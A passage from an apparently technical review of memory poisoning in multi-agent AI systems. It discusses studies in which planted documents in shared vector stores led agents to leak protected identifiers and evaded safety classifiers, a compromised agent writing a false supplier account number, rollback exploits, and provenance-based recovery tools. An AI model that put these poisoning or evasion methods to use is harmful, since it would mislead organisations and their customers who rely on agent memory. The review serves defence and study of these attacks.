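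A quorum makes sense for rare, non-urgent entries that could cause harm that is hard to undo, provided the voters have separate evidence. To verify a supplier's new bank account, for example, one agent could check a signed contract while another contacts the supplier using details already on file. Most of the protection then comes from the sources, and two good ones would protect better than nine agents reading the same note. Louck's two-source rule for risky actions rests on the same idea. For routine notes, a vote would add overhead and give a compromised agent a way to delay the team's work.

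None of these studies measured how independent the voters were. A useful test would give the same false entries to several teams of equal size. Some teams would run on copies of one model and others on different models. Within each group, the agents in some teams would share a memory, and those in other teams would consult separate sources. Researchers would record each agent's vote before any discussion, then compare how often the majority was wrong with the rate expected if the agents' errors were independent, given how often each agent was wrong.

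If different models reading the same memory still failed together, a company would gain little from paying for several models and should spend the money on separate sources. If copies of one model failed together even with separate sources, the company would need both different models and separate sources. The test should include facts that agents cannot work out by reasoning, such as account numbers, because agents that can redo a calculation may look more independent than they would be in a purchasing office.

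## Tracing and removing what a compromised agent wrote

Suppose the company discovers that the researcher is compromised and revokes its access. The researcher's false account number is still in the shared store, and the buyer has repeated it in an entry of its own. The next payment could go to the wrong account, as the last one did. Yang and colleagues' tests showed that such copies can be common.

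Deleting a poisoned entry works well once someone has identified it. When *MemPoison* removed the known poison from a store and repeated the search and the task, clean behaviour returned in more than 90% of the selected cases at each of three difficulty levels. But in a real incident, investigators have to find the entry first, and they may not suspect the memory.

### When poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

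*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied three agents that prepared reports using a shared vector store. One retrieved company policies, another summarised them, and the last wrote the report. The attacker controlled none of the agents but could upload documents. A single document written like an official policy led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules required them to leave out.

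The store kept no record of who had uploaded what, so the planted document lost its provenance as soon as the system stored it. In later sessions, the agents retrieved it as company guidance, and the system saved their reports to the same store. In 59 of 65 usable cases, the agent cited the document as its authority in its written reasoning and then complied.

A company that found the identifiers in its reports might blame the model and retrain it, which would leave the planted document in place. Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods for diagnosing agent failures on 64 cases, all caused by planted documents. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, which is the study's headline result. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The test included no cases in which the model was at fault, so it can't show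 whether any of the methods can tell the two causes apart.

The study also offers a proof that an investigator cannot tell whether the memory is poisoned or the model is faulty by auditing the model. The proof applies only if the investigator never examines or changes the memory. Running the same agents with an empty memory should distinguish the two cases, because a faulty model would keep including the identifiers.

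The study's summary says that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. The detailed results list 508 checkpoints and show that only two of the classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected nothing. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents at upload.

Ahad and colleagues wrote some of the documents for their cases themselves and had a language model derive the rest from real regulations and company handbooks. They designed the documents to get past the classifiers, so the zero is partly a result of the design. Three reviewers, who did not know the purpose, rated the model-written documents for plausibility and for signs of harm. The paper describes a harm scale from 1 (very concerning) to 5 (no concern) but says the study kept documents that scored 2.5 or less. That rule would select the most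 suspicious documents, so the description probably contains a mistake.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. A search for the forbidden field names found them in 19% of outputs, but the figure rose to 88% when a language model judged whether the identifier was present in some form. All five agent models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters.

The study shows that a memory attack can be mistaken for a model failure, but not how often companies make this mistake. Ahad and colleagues say field data show 31 organisations repeatedly retraining their models. That figure comes from Microsoft's investigation, where the 31 companies were the ones planting promotional prompts.

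### Removing entries one at a time

Ahad and colleagues propose counterfactual composition testing to find the cause of a harm. Investigators run the team of agents three times to confirm that the harm recurs in most runs. They then remove the most frequently retrieved memory entry and run the team three more times. If the harm stops, that entry is the cause. Otherwise they put the entry back and try the next one.

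The test found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks and raised no false alarm in 14 harmless scenarios. The reported 87.5% success rate excludes one attack whose harm did not recur. An existing tool that traces poison by examining text found none of the documents. These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all the targets the team had set. Earlier versions found 76% to 84% of the documents, and two of those versions raised a false alarm.

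The method doesn't require judging whether a document looks hostile, which is an advantage against a plausible lie. But it can be slow, since searching a store of 1,000 entries could take 3,000 runs, all with simulated payments.

The test can also fail completely once honest agents have copied the poison. In the supplier case, the researcher's note and the buyer's payment log both contain the false number. If investigators remove only one, the buyer can still find the number in the other, so the harm continues and the test flags neither entry. Investigators would have to remove both together, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the size of the store.

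### A journal of writes and a recovery tool

Investigators need fewer experiments if the system has recorded where each entry came from. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a common format for writing, searching, merging, expiring and deleting entries in different memory systems. Its software keeps a journal that links every write to the entry it produced, so an investigator can trace a poisoned entry to the call that wrote it. The journal also records searches and human reviewers' decisions.

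The software only adds entries to the journal, but anyone who can edit the database file can change or delete them. Munirathinam plans to chain the entries cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. MemLineage's signed derivation records and TMA-NM's tamper-evident log already allow this.

After an attack, memorywire's recovery tool can do three things:

- delete entries that came from untrusted sources;
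- quarantine entries from trusted sources if their text looks like an instruction;
- delete entries with low confidence scores, if the operator chooses.

Operators can preview every change. Deletions are reversible by default, because the tool hides entries from searches and does not erase them.

Munirathinam evaluated recovery with PurgeBench, a benchmark that he also built. It plants 30 poisoned entries of five kinds in a store, applies a recovery method and calculates

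$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R,$$

where $E$ measures how much poison the method removed, $U$ how much useful memory it kept, and $R$ how well it prevented the poison from returning. Doing nothing scores zero because $E = 0$, and wiping the whole store scores zero because $U = 0$.

Deleting by source scored highest of the seven methods, at 0.64. It removed direct, laundered, dormant and procedural poison. A set of content detectors from the security organisation OWASP scored 0.036, because they check for signs of injection and leaked secrets, not plausible falsehoods.

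This is useful evidence that provenance helps with recovery, but it comes from one small test by the tool's own developer. The combined score also doesn't show how much useful memory survived. Deleting by source could remove the laundered entries only if their source field still pointed to an untrusted origin, and the store that Ahad and colleagues studied had no source field.

### Poison inside a useful entry

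The fifth kind of poison in PurgeBench is a hostile instruction inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source. No automatic method removed any of these instructions without also destroying the useful part of the entry. The recovery tool therefore quarantines such entries for a person to review, as MAPLE-Guard does with risky new entries.

The researcher could easily have written an entry like this. Suppose it had correctly noted that the supplier delivers within five days and discounts large orders, then added the false account number. Deleting the note would lose the delivery time and the discount, but keeping it would put the next payment at risk. A person could phone the supplier, remove the number and restore the rest.

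But the tool's automatic check looks for instructions, and an account number isn't one, so somebody would have to select the note for another reason, such as who wrote it. Munirathinam suggests that future tools could remove only the hostile passage, but they would still have to recognise it.

*MemSecBench* (2026) tracked 310 poisoning cases across 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. It found that the main obstacle to selective repair was preserving harmless memories.

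### Three ways to clean up the supplier case

Suppose the real supplier complains on day 50 that nobody has paid it. By then the false account number has passed from the researcher's note into three later entries:

$$\text{note} \rightarrow \text{payment log} \rightarrow \text{monthly summary} \rightarrow \text{payment template}$$

The researcher wrote the note on day 1, and the buyer logged its payment on day 22. On day 30 the reviewer summarised that payment along with 39 correct ones. On day 40 the buyer used that summary to make a template that also holds the correct accounts of 11 other suppliers. Of the researcher's 300 entries, 299 are true, and the agents have added 900 good entries to the store since day 1.

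| Method | Poisoned entries removed | What it misses | Good data it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything the researcher wrote | 1 of 4 | The log, summary and template, which other agents wrote | 299 true entries |
| Delete the note and all its descendants | 4 of 4, if the system recorded every link | Descendants with a missing link, and any unrelated lies by the researcher | The record of the payment, the summary of 39 correct payments and 11 correct accounts |
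| Restore the store as it was before day 1 | 4 of 4 | Lies from before day 1, and copies in agents' private memories | 900 good entries |

None of these methods gets the money back.

Deleting descendants looks best here, but it depends on how the system records each entry's sources. If the reviewer's summary doesn't list its sources, the system can trace the note only as far as the payment log, and the summary and template stay in memory. A system can avoid such gaps by counting everything in an agent's prompt as a source, but then the number of descendants grows fast. If each entry, starting with the note, is in the prompt when agents write five more, three rounds produce $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ descendants. Many of them may have nothing to do with the account number.

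The company can lose less by hiding suspect entries first and rebuilding them afterwards. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method by Zhao and colleagues that withdraws everything derived from an invalid entry, then restores only what it has validated and what no longer depends on withdrawn material. In the supplier case, the company would hide the summary and the template, rebuild the summary from the 39 correct payment logs, and make a new template from the rebuilt summary.

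It should correct the payment log instead of deleting it, because the payment really happened and the bank will want the details. It should also hold back the researcher's other 299 entries until someone has checked them, starting with any that could affect a payment.

### How rollback can cause new harm

Few systems can undo changes to memory. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues categorized, only 27 offer rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. *memorywire* and *MemSecBench* are early attempts to measure this.

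Ding and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues, also warn that attackers can exploit rollback. After a system restores an earlier state, an agent may repeat a request in slightly different words. An outside service then treats the request as new and carries it out again. The restored state may also contain approvals that the agent has already used.

In the supplier case, restoring the store to its state before day 1 would erase the record of every invoice paid since then. The buyer could take those invoices for unpaid and pay them again. If the snapshot included permissions, the rollback would also restore the researcher's write access. An insider with genuine invoices to collect could profit by provoking a rollback, for example by planting a falsehood obvious enough to be found.

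Ding and colleagues report a remedy in which the system records actions that cannot be undone. If an agent repeats one after a rollback, the system returns the recorded result without sending the request again. The company would need to keep that record outside the snapshot, along with revoked permissions and used approvals.

### What to record before an incident

Most of this information is impossible to reconstruct afterwards, so the system has to record it from the start:

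- A permanent identifier for each entry, with its writer, time and original source. Cognee, one of the memory systems that memorywire supports, doesn't reveal the identifier needed to delete a single entry, so memorywire cannot remove one there.
- The entries in an agent's prompt whenever it writes something or acts. A log showing only that a search took place isn't enough because, as *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* found, it doesn't show which entry led to the action.
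- Every promotion, merge, summary and deletion, with links between the old and new entries.
- Every payment, message or other outside action, and the approval it used.
- Regular snapshots, kept for longer than a poisoned entry is likely to lie unused.

The source label must also last as long as the entry. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a defence that tracks untrusted data but keeps its labels only for the current session. In 101 of 110 tests, losing the label let the attack succeed in the next session. When they stored the label in the database with the entry, it survived in all 110 tests, and a filter using it blocked 107 of the attacks. A summary of the document could still enter the store without the label.

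Agents should not be able to edit these records, because a compromised agent could then hide what it did. But Ding and colleagues note that a log nobody can change may conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. The company could keep only identifiers and links in the permanent log and store the text separately, where it can be deleted. Investigators could still follow the chain from the note to the template, but they could not read any erased text.
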